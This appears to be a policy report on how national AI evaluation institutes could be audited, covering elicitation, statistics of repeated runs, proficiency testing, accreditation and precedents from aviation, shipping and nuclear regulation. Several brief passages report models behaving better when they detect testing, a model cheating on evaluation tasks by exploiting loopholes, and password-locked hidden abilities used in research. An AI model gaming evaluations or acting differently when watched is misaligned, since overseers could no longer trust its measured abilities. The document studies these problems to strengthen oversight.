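Shortly before releasing a model, the developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished version. The institute's staff decide which dangers to look for, such as hacking skill or knowledge of biological weapons, and choose tasks that would reveal them. They connect the model to the tools it needs, let it try each task several times, score the attempts, and report to the developer and usually to their own government. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests and fixes before the developer decides whether to release the model.

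The easiest mistake in evaluating a model is to stop testing too soon. A model may fail a task when given a plain instruction but succeed with better tools, more attempts or more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". An institute that does it badly will understate the model's danger, and hardly anyone will complain, because the developer wants to release the model and the government may want the investment.

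An institute's evaluation may produce poor results for reasons outside its control. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. If the developer leaves the safeguards on, for example, a refusal to help with an attack does not show whether the model could have carried it out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

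Test questions can also leak into the data on which developers train their models. A model may then get high marks from memory, or refuse exactly those requests that it met in training, so a leak can make it look either more capable or safer than it is. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US testing centre and held back for this reason. (The centre has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

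Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave better when tested. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell such a model from a safe one. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

Even a good test's findings may be softened before publication. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had earlier evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same condition and under a non-disclosure agreement. A national institute that relies on a developer's goodwill could face similar demands, and it also answers to a minister. An auditor could ask to compare the institute's drafts with its published reports.

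### Ten runs, or three ways of scoring

AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

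It is tempting to conclude that the newer version succeeds twice as often. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that would fit the results reasonably well:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the two overlap a good deal. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. With 50 runs of each version and the same observed rates of 30% and 60%, the intervals would be 19–44% and 46–72%, which do not overlap.

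The newer version is probably better, because it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder. For some decisions the difference hardly matters, since three successes already prove that the model can take over such a network. An auditor should worry more about an institute that reports no successes. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, so a regulator who took them as proof that a model was harmless could be badly wrong. Partial progress helps in judging such results, because the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April, and a similar figure for a model that never finished would be a warning.

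METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, a problem that extra runs would not have solved. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that cheating here means breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes.

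METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that, according to R&D World, ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

Two competent institutes could therefore give Sol identical tasks, obtain identical transcripts and publish figures that differ more than twentyfold. The lowest figure may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately without the loopholes. The highest probably overstates it, because most real jobs don't have the same loopholes. An auditor could check whether each institute chose its scoring rule before seeing the results, and whether it published the figures the other rules would give.

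### Four checks on an institute's work

The easiest check is to read the institute's records. The auditor, rather than the institute, picks a few evaluations and asks for the instructions, settings, scores and full transcripts of the model's attempts. Transcripts can reveal faults missing from a summary, such as a missing file that made a task impossible. They won't show an ability that nobody tried to elicit, so the auditor must know current methods well enough to notice what the staff didn't try.

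Auditors who watch a test can see whether the regulator's staff can do what their documents describe, and whether they run the model themselves or leave this to the developer's engineers. But staff take more care when an auditor is present, and a week-long visit would cover only one or two tests.

Repeating a test gives stronger evidence. If the auditor uses the same settings and the result differs by more than chance would explain, the institute has probably made a mistake or misreported something. The auditor can then change the tools or instructions to find out how far the conclusion depended on the institute's choices. The auditor needs the same version of the model, which the developer may since have altered or withdrawn. The developer must also consent, unless a law compels access. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could reproduce or verify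 the escapes of AI models that they disclosed in 2026.

In blind proficiency testing, an organizer gives several institutes the same model and compares their results with an answer that only the organizer knows. Laboratories in other fields commonly get a score of this kind:

score = (institute's result − reference value) ÷ expected spread

A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score below −3 or above 3 is a failure. Suppose the organizer has established, from hundreds of runs, that a model completes a certain attack 40% of the time. The expected spread for ten runs is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10), or about 15 percentage points, so an institute could report anywhere from one to seven successes and pass. With 50 runs, it would have to report between 14 and 26 successes to pass. A useful proficiency test therefore needs many runs or many tasks.

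The organizer also has to know the right answer, which is harder for AI than for chemistry. It could train a model to show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password, as researchers have done to study elicitation. This would be more reliable than averaging the participants' results, because few institutes can run such tests and they might all miss the same ability. An institute that failed to find the hidden ability would fail the test, even if its paperwork was good. In chemistry, reporting more lead than a sample contains is an error, but an institute that found more ability than the organizer had planted would deserve credit.

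These purpose-built models are usually smaller than frontier models and their hidden abilities are artificial, so an institute that evaluates them well may still fail with OpenAI's next model. The institute may also assign its best people to an exercise it knows is a test. The organizer could reduce this problem by disguising the model as an ordinary submission, but that would require a developer's help.

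### Laboratory accreditation

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It must show that its staff are competent and impartial, its methods work, it knows how uncertain its results are, and it keeps proper records. An accreditation body sends assessors, including people who know the field. Australia's accreditation body, NATA, gives them a 72-page guide, *Technical Assessor Information and Guidance Document* (2025). Accreditation covers specific kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead may not be accredited to test for arsenic. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for organizations that run proficiency tests.

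Accreditation bodies evaluate each other as well. Those that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, established by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation in 2000, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. An importer can then rely on a test report from a foreign laboratory without inspecting the laboratory or knowing much about its country. The IAIO would apply similar reasoning on a larger scale, but mutual recognition covers only the competence of laboratories. It doesn't oblige a government to allow the product on its market, or to punish a country whose laboratories lack accreditation.

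Much of ISO/IEC 17025 would suit an AI evaluation institute, especially the requirements on impartiality, uncertainty and records. The requirement for proven methods would be harder to meet. A water laboratory can check its instruments against a sample with a known amount of lead, but no frontier model has an agreed level of hacking ability to test against. A method that revealed everything last year's model could do may also miss some of what this year's can do. Accreditors could assess how an institute develops and checks new methods instead of approving each one, but they would depend more on their own assessors' judgement. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* has a roadmap for standards bodies in which certification and assurance come third, after coordinating AI standards and writing them faster.

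Accreditation would probably suit some kinds of test better than others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine high-risk industries, mainly in the United States. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and public bodies judge only the auditors, whereas in aviation public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. The study found more public involvement where the possible harm was greater, the risks less certain, the information more sensitive and the claims costlier to verify. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical AI tests, especially those needing access to a model's internals, and suggests that private firms could do simpler ones under public oversight. An accreditation certificate might be enough for a firm that runs standard question sets, but an auditor would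 want to repeat some of the work of a national institute that does the dangerous tests.

### The network's joint tests

The work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to an international comparison of institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It has published three joint exercises, starting with a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a February 2025 exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. That exercise also included cybersecurity.

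The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes its two parts. In the part Singapore led, two models worked through 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. In one kind of task, the agent was asked to post some messages from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that message out or ask the user what to do. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then assessed it themselves. The annotators could see the models' verdicts, which may have made them agree with the models too often.

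Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks. They agreed on a common set-up with ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on one set of tasks than on the other. Changing the instructions had no significant effect. More randomness in the answers made one model perform worse but barely affected the other.

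On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results across repeated attempts on 45 tasks and the other on 39. An institute that attempted each task only once would have misjudged many of these by chance. The uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, but that doesn't show that five runs are enough for The Last Ones, because the exercise averaged over dozens of tasks and The Last Ones is a single scenario.

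Another 2025 finding is already risky to use as a general rule. Neither model gained much from more than a million tokens per attempt, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped the model that kept running out of tokens. But The Decoder reports that the newest models' progress on The Last Ones rises steeply past a million tokens. The results don't conflict, because the tasks differ, but an auditor who made the 2025 finding a standard would approve an institute that stopped its 2026 tests far too early.

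The exercise was not a proficiency test, because the institutes shared their set-up and knew what the others were doing, nobody graded them, and Seah and colleagues state that test results were not the main focus. The network could make its next exercise a proficiency test by having members work separately on a model with a hidden ability. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, but it would be one of the members tested, so the test would need an outside organizer.

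There has been no sign of this so far. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network most recently produced guidance for outside evaluators, completed around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and keep logs. An auditor could use it as a first checklist for reading an institute's records. The network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

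### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues, who include Robert Trager, also coded what each member had done in the three exercises. They define an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources, can run and repeat the tests, and can continue the work over time. By these standards, taking part in a joint exercise is much weaker evidence that a member can evaluate models independently than one might expect.

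The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools for the third exercise, translated material into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but Singapore ran the fraud tasks. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country had chosen its role. Automatic scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to spot those errors had little control over the scoring tools.

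An auditor should therefore ask an institute to run a test from start to finish instead of giving it credit for belonging to the network. The auditor would also have to assess the institute's skill separately from its access to computing power. On the public record, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but no computing power of its own. Such an institute might do well in a proficiency test if the organizer supplied the computers, yet be unable to examine a newly released model without help.

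### Secrecy, cost and skilled people

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers worry about exposing their systems and evaluators about exposing their unpublished tests. An auditor who repeated an evaluation would need access to both, and might come from a rival country. In an article for the network, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but should withhold dangerous data and successful ways around safeguards. An auditor judging a test on biological weapons would need that withheld material most.

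Proficiency tests avoid much of the problem, because a purpose-built model contains no company's secrets and the institute need not reveal its own questions. The organizer would still have to prevent the test material from leaking. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes an American programme, begun in July 2026, that runs models in a closed environment on data their developers cannot use for training. The programme grades models rather than institutes, but an organizer of proficiency tests could copy the arrangement.

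Repeating evaluations would be expensive. One full baseline in the 2025 cybersecurity exercise comes to 2,380 runs, with two models making ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, so the maximum is about 6 billion tokens, although many runs ended early. An auditor could therefore repeat only a small part of an institute's work, and should start with the tests that decided whether a model was released. France's institute similarly advises evaluators to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

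The shortage of experts is harder to solve than the shortage of money. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public auditing of advanced AI could need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States. Anyone auditing their work would have to be at least as skilled, since only someone who can draw out a model's hidden abilities will notice when an institute has failed to. If the IAIO borrowed auditors from the institutes, a British evaluator might grade the American institute one year and be followed by an American grading Britain's AISI the next. Proficiency tests would need fewer experts, because a small team could prepare one hidden ability and use it to test every institute in the world.

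## Voluntary peer review or mandatory audit

None of these checks can begin until a government lets the auditors in. The terms of an assessment involve four separate choices: whether a state may refuse, who assesses it, whether outsiders see the result, and whether failure has consequences for the state. Diplomats usually combine these choices into two options, describing them as voluntary peer review, in which experts from other states give advice, and mandatory audit, which every member of an organization must accept.

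| Scheme | May a state refuse? | Who assesses it? | Do outsiders see the result? | Does failure cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 1996–1998 | Yes | ICAO teams | No | No |
| ICAO since 1999 | No | ICAO teams, many members on loan from governments | Other members at first, later everyone | Other states may restrict its airlines |
| Shipping, 2006–2015 | Yes | Officials from other states | Mostly if the state agrees | No |
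| Shipping since 2016 | No | Officials from other states, with some staff auditors | Other members; the public only if the state agrees | No direct penalty |
| FATF | Refusal itself leads to a review | Experts from other governments | Yes | Possible listing, which makes banks cautious |
| Nuclear regulators (IAEA) | Yes | Senior regulators from other states | Usually, with the state's agreement | No |
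| Medicines regulators (WHO) | Yes | WHO staff and outside experts | Only the names of countries that do well | Its vaccine makers can lose sales to UN buyers |
| G7 reporting on AI | Yes; it covers companies | The company itself | Yes | No |

FATF uses peer reviewers, but a bad report can drive foreign business away from a country. Shipping audits are compulsory, although the public may never see the results. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses only governments that ask, but some have little practical choice.

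### How ICAO's audits became compulsory

In 1992 ICAO's Assembly acknowledged that some members might have difficulty overseeing their airlines, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Three years later some states complained that ICAO had no means of ensuring that members met their obligations. The FAA's ratings of foreign regulators probably added to the pressure on ICAO, because a government that resented them had a reason to prefer ratings from an organization it belonged to.

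ICAO began in 1996 by assessing states that volunteered. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that donations from member states paid for the assessments, which covered only pilot licensing, flight operations and airworthiness. Only the assessed state saw the results. ICAO carried out 67 assessments in two years, so it reached at most 36% of its 185 members.

That was enough to confirm that weak oversight was a worldwide problem. The volunteers may not have been typical, since confident governments had little to fear and struggling ones wanted help, but ICAO didn't need a precise estimate. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and recommended a mandatory programme. The Assembly agreed in October 1998, and compulsory audits began on 1 January 1999.

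ICAO now paid for the audits from its regular budget, and every member had to sign the same memorandum unchanged. Warwick (1998) described the programme as ICAO's first "enforcement" powers, although ICAO still could not punish anyone. Flight International reported that a few governments refused the audits on grounds of sovereignty. ICAO hoped to win them over by having an outside firm check its own audit section against ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. The section met the standard in 2002.

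ICAO opened up its audit results in stages. From 1999 every member could read a summary of each audit, and after the audits expanded to all the safety annexes, members received the full reports. In 2006 the aviation chiefs agreed to put results on ICAO's public website. By July 2008 anyone could look up first-cycle results for 162 states (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). ICAO says this openness made states fix their problems faster, though it gives no figures.

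Governments gave up the right to refuse ICAO audits about seven years before they agreed to make the results public. The reverse order would probably have been harder to negotiate, because in 1998 a minister could accept an audit without expecting newspapers to publish the results.

### The slower change in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, took much longer. A ship is subject to the safety law of its flag state, the country that registers it, and some flag states register far more ships than they can properly supervise. In 1999 a UN commission invited IMO to develop binding measures to make flag states apply international rules. IMO's *Historic background* says the members first created a voluntary scheme. They also extended it to the duties of port and coastal states because some members thought it focused too much on flag states.

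The voluntary audits ran from September 2006 to December 2015 and reached 67 member states, fewer than two in five. In July 2009, IMO's Council decided to phase in compulsory audits, which meant amending a series of shipping treaties. IHO's *IMO Audit Scheme*, a paper for a meeting of hydrographers, gives January 2015 as the planned date for the amendments to enter into force. They entered into force a year late, almost 17 years after the UN commission's request.

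Making audits compulsory roughly doubled their pace. By March 2023 IMO had audited 100 of its 175 members under the new scheme, according to PortNews' *100 audits completed under IMO Member State Audit Scheme* (2023). That is about 14 a year, compared with seven a year before. But after seven years 75 members had not had a compulsory audit, so a legal duty to accept auditors is of limited use until the organization has enough of them. Mandatory audits can still be done by peers, since the teams consist mainly of officials whom member states nominate, as Hellenic Shipping News' *100 audits completed under IMO Member State Audit Scheme* explains.

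Disclosure changed less than participation. According to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*, one authorised person from each member state can read other states' audit reports, but the public sees only what the audited state allows. Everyone else gets anonymous summaries of lessons from the audits. The October 2023 summary came two years after the previous one and covered seven audits. A shipping company choosing where to register a vessel, or an insurer setting its premium, can learn nothing from these summaries about any particular flag state.

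### What the reviewers told Japan

The IAEA reviews nuclear regulators only when their governments ask. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but "a mutual learning mechanism". In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days examining Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

NISA's independence was an obvious question. IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* shows that NISA was part of the agency that planned Japan's energy supply and managed nuclear energy policy, and that this agency belonged to the economy ministry. IAEA standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology.

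The reviewers concluded that NISA met this requirement. They noted that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and they suggested that future legislation could make NISA's independence clearer. A suggestion ranked below a recommendation, and this one was not among the five points they considered most urgent. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice in 2007 as after the Fukushima accident. That is fair regarding the division of roles between the safety bodies, but the 2007 report was far milder on independence.

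Japan had also asked for a narrow review, which covered only power plants. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the government inquiry's report on Fukushima, adds that the review did not use the IAEA's standard on nuclear emergencies. Reviewers had applied that standard in Britain, France, the United States and five other countries.

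About two weeks after the reviewers left, an earthquake hit the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, which they had visited. Rechecking the seismic safety of the country's plants then took up much of NISA's time. NISA also got a new head that July. The reviewers had warned that rotating staff every two or three years gave officials too little time to build expertise, yet NISA's next two heads each served about two years, according to the list in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021).

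The IAEA's guidelines call for a follow-up visit after about two years. In August 2009 NISA invited the experts back for February 2010, but in November 2009 it asked them to postpone, saying that a broader review of regulation was unfinished and that the seismic work would increase. Officials later told the government inquiry that they had agreed to issue a new invitation only once they were confident of having answers. NISA had still not invited the experts back when the tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011.

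The government inquiry found it hard to say that NISA had sufficiently fulfilled its role. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* adds that regulators knew they needed to update national guides in light of IAEA standards but mostly failed to do so. A separate, harsher parliamentary inquiry described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, the plant's operator, as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Scientific American quotes the inquiry's finding that regulators knew structural reinforcement was needed but left the operator to act on its own.

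Compulsory audits might not have prevented the accident. A compulsory follow-up would have taken place in February 2010, but thirteen months was little time to prepare a plant for a tsunami that its owner and regulator did not expect. Morimoto and Sawada, both Japanese nuclear specialists, think the accident might have happened even under stricter rules on power failures. Compulsion would also not have corrected the reviewers' mistake about independence. They accepted a minister's legal duty as evidence of how the system worked, and a mandatory team using the same test would probably have reached the same conclusion. The reviewers needed to ask when NISA had last forced an unwilling operator to spend money on safety.

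Peer review has worked better when the regulator wanted criticism. In 1992, loose insulation partly blocked the inlet of an emergency cooling pump at Sweden's Barsebäck plant, a fault that no country's safety reviews had considered. Morimoto and Sawada recount that the head of the Swedish regulator asked his government to have outsiders examine his agency's competence. The reviewers found good work but many undocumented procedures, and the agency built a quality management system in response.

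Japan replaced NISA in 2012 and invited the IAEA back in January 2016. This mission covered much more than the 2007 one, including emergency preparedness (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan*, 2016). The team praised the new regulator's independence and transparency but wanted stronger technical skills and better inspections (IAEA, 2016). A Japanese official who assisted the team said that the 2007 mission had also raised the need for better inspections and that Japan had never acted on it (*IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016). This time the follow-up took place, but four years after the review rather than two (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan*, 2020).

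### Vaccine makers and their regulators

WHO's benchmarking of medicines regulators is also voluntary, but governments have a commercial reason to take part. A regulator first assesses itself on tasks such as approving medicines, inspecting factories and watching for side effects. A team of WHO staff and outside experts then visits and rates the regulator from level 1 to level 4. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. WHO publishes the names of countries that reach levels 3 and 4 but, unlike FATF, doesn't publicly single out those that fall short.

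The rating matters because UNICEF and other UN agencies generally buy vaccines that WHO has "prequalified". A manufacturer can get prequalification only if the national regulator that oversees its vaccine has reached level 3 for vaccines. WHO then checks the vaccine and the factory separately. In 2011, under an earlier version of the assessment, WHO found that China's regulator met its standards, so Chinese companies could begin to apply. WHO prequalified the first Chinese vaccine, against Japanese encephalitis, in 2013.

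This scheme is the closest of these to the IAIO, because a country's companies lose a market if its regulator falls short. It also includes a separate check on each product, which catches some of what a regulator misses. The IAIO would leave product checks to national authorities.

The incentive works because a few large buyers follow a common rule and want safe vaccines anyway. It has little effect on a country that exports no vaccines, however badly its regulator protects patients at home. A failing grade could also create problems for the buyers. UNICEF gets a large share of its vaccines from factories in India and would have trouble replacing that supply if India's regulator lost its status. No comparable group buys AI on behalf of many countries, though governments could create one by agreeing on common rules for their own purchases.

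### Candour or coverage

Supporters of voluntary review argue that officials are more candid when they face no penalty for what they admit. An AI regulator with only two people who can run a difficult test might tell a visiting colleague but hide the shortage from an auditor whose report could close export markets. The IAEA tries to protect this candour by warning readers not to compare the number of findings in different countries' reports.

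The argument is plausible, but Japan's experience gives it little support. The 2007 team praised NISA's "open, transparent and learning attitude" but missed how much NISA deferred to the industry. Officials can be sincere and still fail to mention an arrangement they no longer notice. Although penalties would make them more guarded, removing penalties doesn't give reviewers better evidence.

The argument that peer review helps regulators learn is stronger for AI than for aviation. Nobody has a settled way to measure a model's dangerous abilities, so a visiting expert may have as much to learn as the host, and a fixed list of audit questions could keep a bad method in use. Voluntary review is also easier to start, because a government can try it in one small area without accepting that foreigners have a right to judge its regulator. But letting governments choose what is reviewed can leave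 out important areas, as happened when Japan excluded emergencies.

The strongest argument for mandatory audits is that they cover more countries. Governments with the most to hide can decline a voluntary review, and in shipping most member states still hadn't volunteered after nine years. ICAO's compulsory audits have reached nearly all of its members. In a mandatory audit, everyone also answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare the answers. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an AI regulator's test results could do little with a favorable report whose scope the regulator had chosen.

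Whether an audit is mandatory does not determine whether it has consequences, as shipping and vaccines show. A state can ignore the findings of a mandatory audit if nobody outside hears about them, and it will often volunteer for an optional one if its exporters depend on the result.

An AI body could keep some of the candour of peer review by separating advice from grading. A regulator could invite experts from other countries for a confidential visit a year before its audit, and the body would bar those advisers from joining the audit team or sharing what they had learned. This would need twice as many experts in a field that has very few. It would also let a weak regulator rehearse its answers, although it could lead the regulator to make useful changes before the audit, such as hiring testers and opening overdue investigations.

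### Voluntary reporting on AI

International reporting on AI is still almost entirely voluntary, and much of it concerns companies. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round.

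Company reports under the OECD framework give regulators and journalists specific statements to hold a company to. But each company describes itself in its own words, and the OECD doesn't verify the descriptions. The framework also doesn't require governments to explain how their regulators work. As a step towards certification, it is weaker than ICAO's 1996 assessments, for which ICAO at least sent people to check.

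UNESCO comes closer to reviewing states with its readiness assessment, for which dozens of governments have volunteered. The assessment examines a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure against UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It doesn't rank countries, and a poor result carries no penalty. Because it covers subjects from education to culture, it can help a government starting from nothing, but it is of little use for judging whether a regulator could stop a dangerous release.

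Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models, and companies promised early warnings, according to BetaKit. The six governments that signed could also review each other's AI regulators. France and Canada would have the most to show reviewers, since Mistral is based in France and Cohere in Canada. This pilot would not need a treaty, and six countries are enough to find out which audit questions produce useful answers.

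### Setting a date for compulsory audits

A new AI body could begin with voluntary audits and make them compulsory on a date set in its founding agreement. Governments often accept a duty more readily when it is a few years away. The delay would also give weak regulators time to hire staff and let the body test its audit questions before much depended on them. ICAO and IMO both moved from voluntary to compulsory audits, but each had to win agreement to the change after its voluntary scheme had begun. Setting the date in advance would avoid that second negotiation.

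ICAO's voluntary period lasted about three years and IMO's more than nine. Even three years would be long for AI, and nine would be far too long. ICAO could plan to audit every member within three years partly because the audits would cover only three annexes. The plan required about 62 audits a year, more than four times ICAO's present rate. An AI body could likewise begin with a regulator's legal powers, testing staff and handling of incidents, and first visit countries with frontier developers or very large data centres.

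The lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle. When ICAO and IMO made audits compulsory, their members had already spent decades agreeing on the rules that auditors would apply. An AI body would have to write its rules during the voluntary period, and governments that disliked audits could delay them by delaying the drafting. Late standards have helped delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The founding agreement could therefore list a few minimum powers that national regulators must have, which auditors could check if fuller standards were not ready.

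Members could still vote to postpone the date, and those that had done badly in a voluntary review would have good reason to, so the agreement could require a large majority for any postponement. It should also state what changes on the date. If it says only that audits become mandatory, members may later disagree about publishing the results. It seems sensible to start publishing results when audits become mandatory, since IMO's example suggests that they can stay secret long after members lose the right to refuse an audit. Trade penalties could wait until repeated audits had shown that different teams gave the same regulator similar marks.

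Setting a date for audits to become mandatory does not bind governments that never join. ICAO and IMO could impose audits on nearly every state because nearly all were already members and wanted their aircraft and ships to keep crossing borders. A new AI body would start with only the states that signed up. If the United States and China stayed out, its audits would become compulsory only for governments already willing to accept them.

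## Barring AI products from uncertified countries

A government can avoid audits by staying out of a new AI body, but other countries can still refuse to buy its AI. Trager and colleagues propose that members ban imports of "goods that integrate AI systems" from uncertified jurisdictions. A customs officer applying that rule would need to know whether a product contains AI, where its developer made the model, and whether that country was certified.

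Customs officers classify goods mainly by what they are made of and what they do, so a washing machine usually has the same customs code whether or not it runs an AI model. Officers would have to rely on importers to declare the AI, and an importer might not know that a product contains it. Members would also have to agree on what counts as AI. A broad definition would cover spam filters, while one based on the amount of computation used in training would require a figure that few importers have.

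A model's country of origin can be even harder to determine. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had made by training Llama, from the American company Meta, on text generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. Meta had done most of the computation, but DeepSeek added the reasoning ability that made people want to download the model. Customs law often assigns a product to the country where it last changed substantially, which would probably make this model Chinese. But an officer who checked only China's certificate would learn nothing about how the United States had supervised Meta's work.

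The IAIO's published list should make certificates easy to check, but the rule would have to specify the date on which a country must have been certified. If a country lost its certificate in March, a model that its regulator had properly supervised in January might already be running in thousands of foreign products. Requiring everyone to replace that model would cost a lot and do little for safety.

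### A chatbot, a car and a set of weights

Customs officers can't stop a foreign chatbot at the border, because users send text to a server abroad and get text back. The importing government would have to act through other companies. It could order app stores to remove the chatbot, forbid banks to process payments for it, and fine local businesses that buy access. Italy's data-protection authority took a similar step in early 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still run the downloadable versions of its models.

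A ban would work best on large customers such as banks and hospitals, because they keep invoices and have lawyers. But even they might not know they were buying a banned product, because a local software company can pass their questions to a foreign model and return the answers under its own brand. The law would have to make such companies disclose their suppliers.

If engineers used an uncertified country's AI to design part of a car, the finished part would look like any other. To detect the AI's use, an inspector would need design records from the manufacturer and perhaps hundreds of suppliers. There is also little safety reason to check, since road and crash tests can show whether the car is safe, whatever tools its designers used. The only purpose of banning the car would be to put pressure on the country that made the tools.

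Banning cars that contain an uncertified country's driving model is more practical, because there are few car manufacturers and they already keep track of the software they install. The United States has a comparable rule, which from model year 2027 bars cars with certain driving or communications software from suppliers linked to China or Russia. Manufacturers and importers have to declare that they comply. Certification would depend on how the supplier's country regulates AI rather than on who controls the supplier, but much of the paperwork could be the same.

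Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest AI products to keep out, because copies remain available whether or not the developer's country is certified. If a company built a medical scanner around such a model, an inspector with access to the scanner's files could identify an exact copy of the weights by its digital fingerprint, but any further training would change the fingerprint. The inspector could then compare the weights in more detail, or compare the two models' answers, but either method would be less certain and require specialist work.

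Even a successful ban on the scanner might hardly affect the country it was meant to punish. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from the scanner, so the manufacturer would pay most of the cost of replacing it. The developer might lose some influence, or customers for its paid services.

### The EU's yellow and red cards

The European Union has a similar problem with fish, because nobody can tell from a fillet whether the fish was caught legally. Since 2010, the EU has admitted most sea fish only with a catch certificate from the vessel's flag state, as the European Commission's *Illegal fishing* explains. The EU also judges the flag states, because a certificate guarantees little if the state doesn't control its vessels, as EU auditors point out in a 2022 report.

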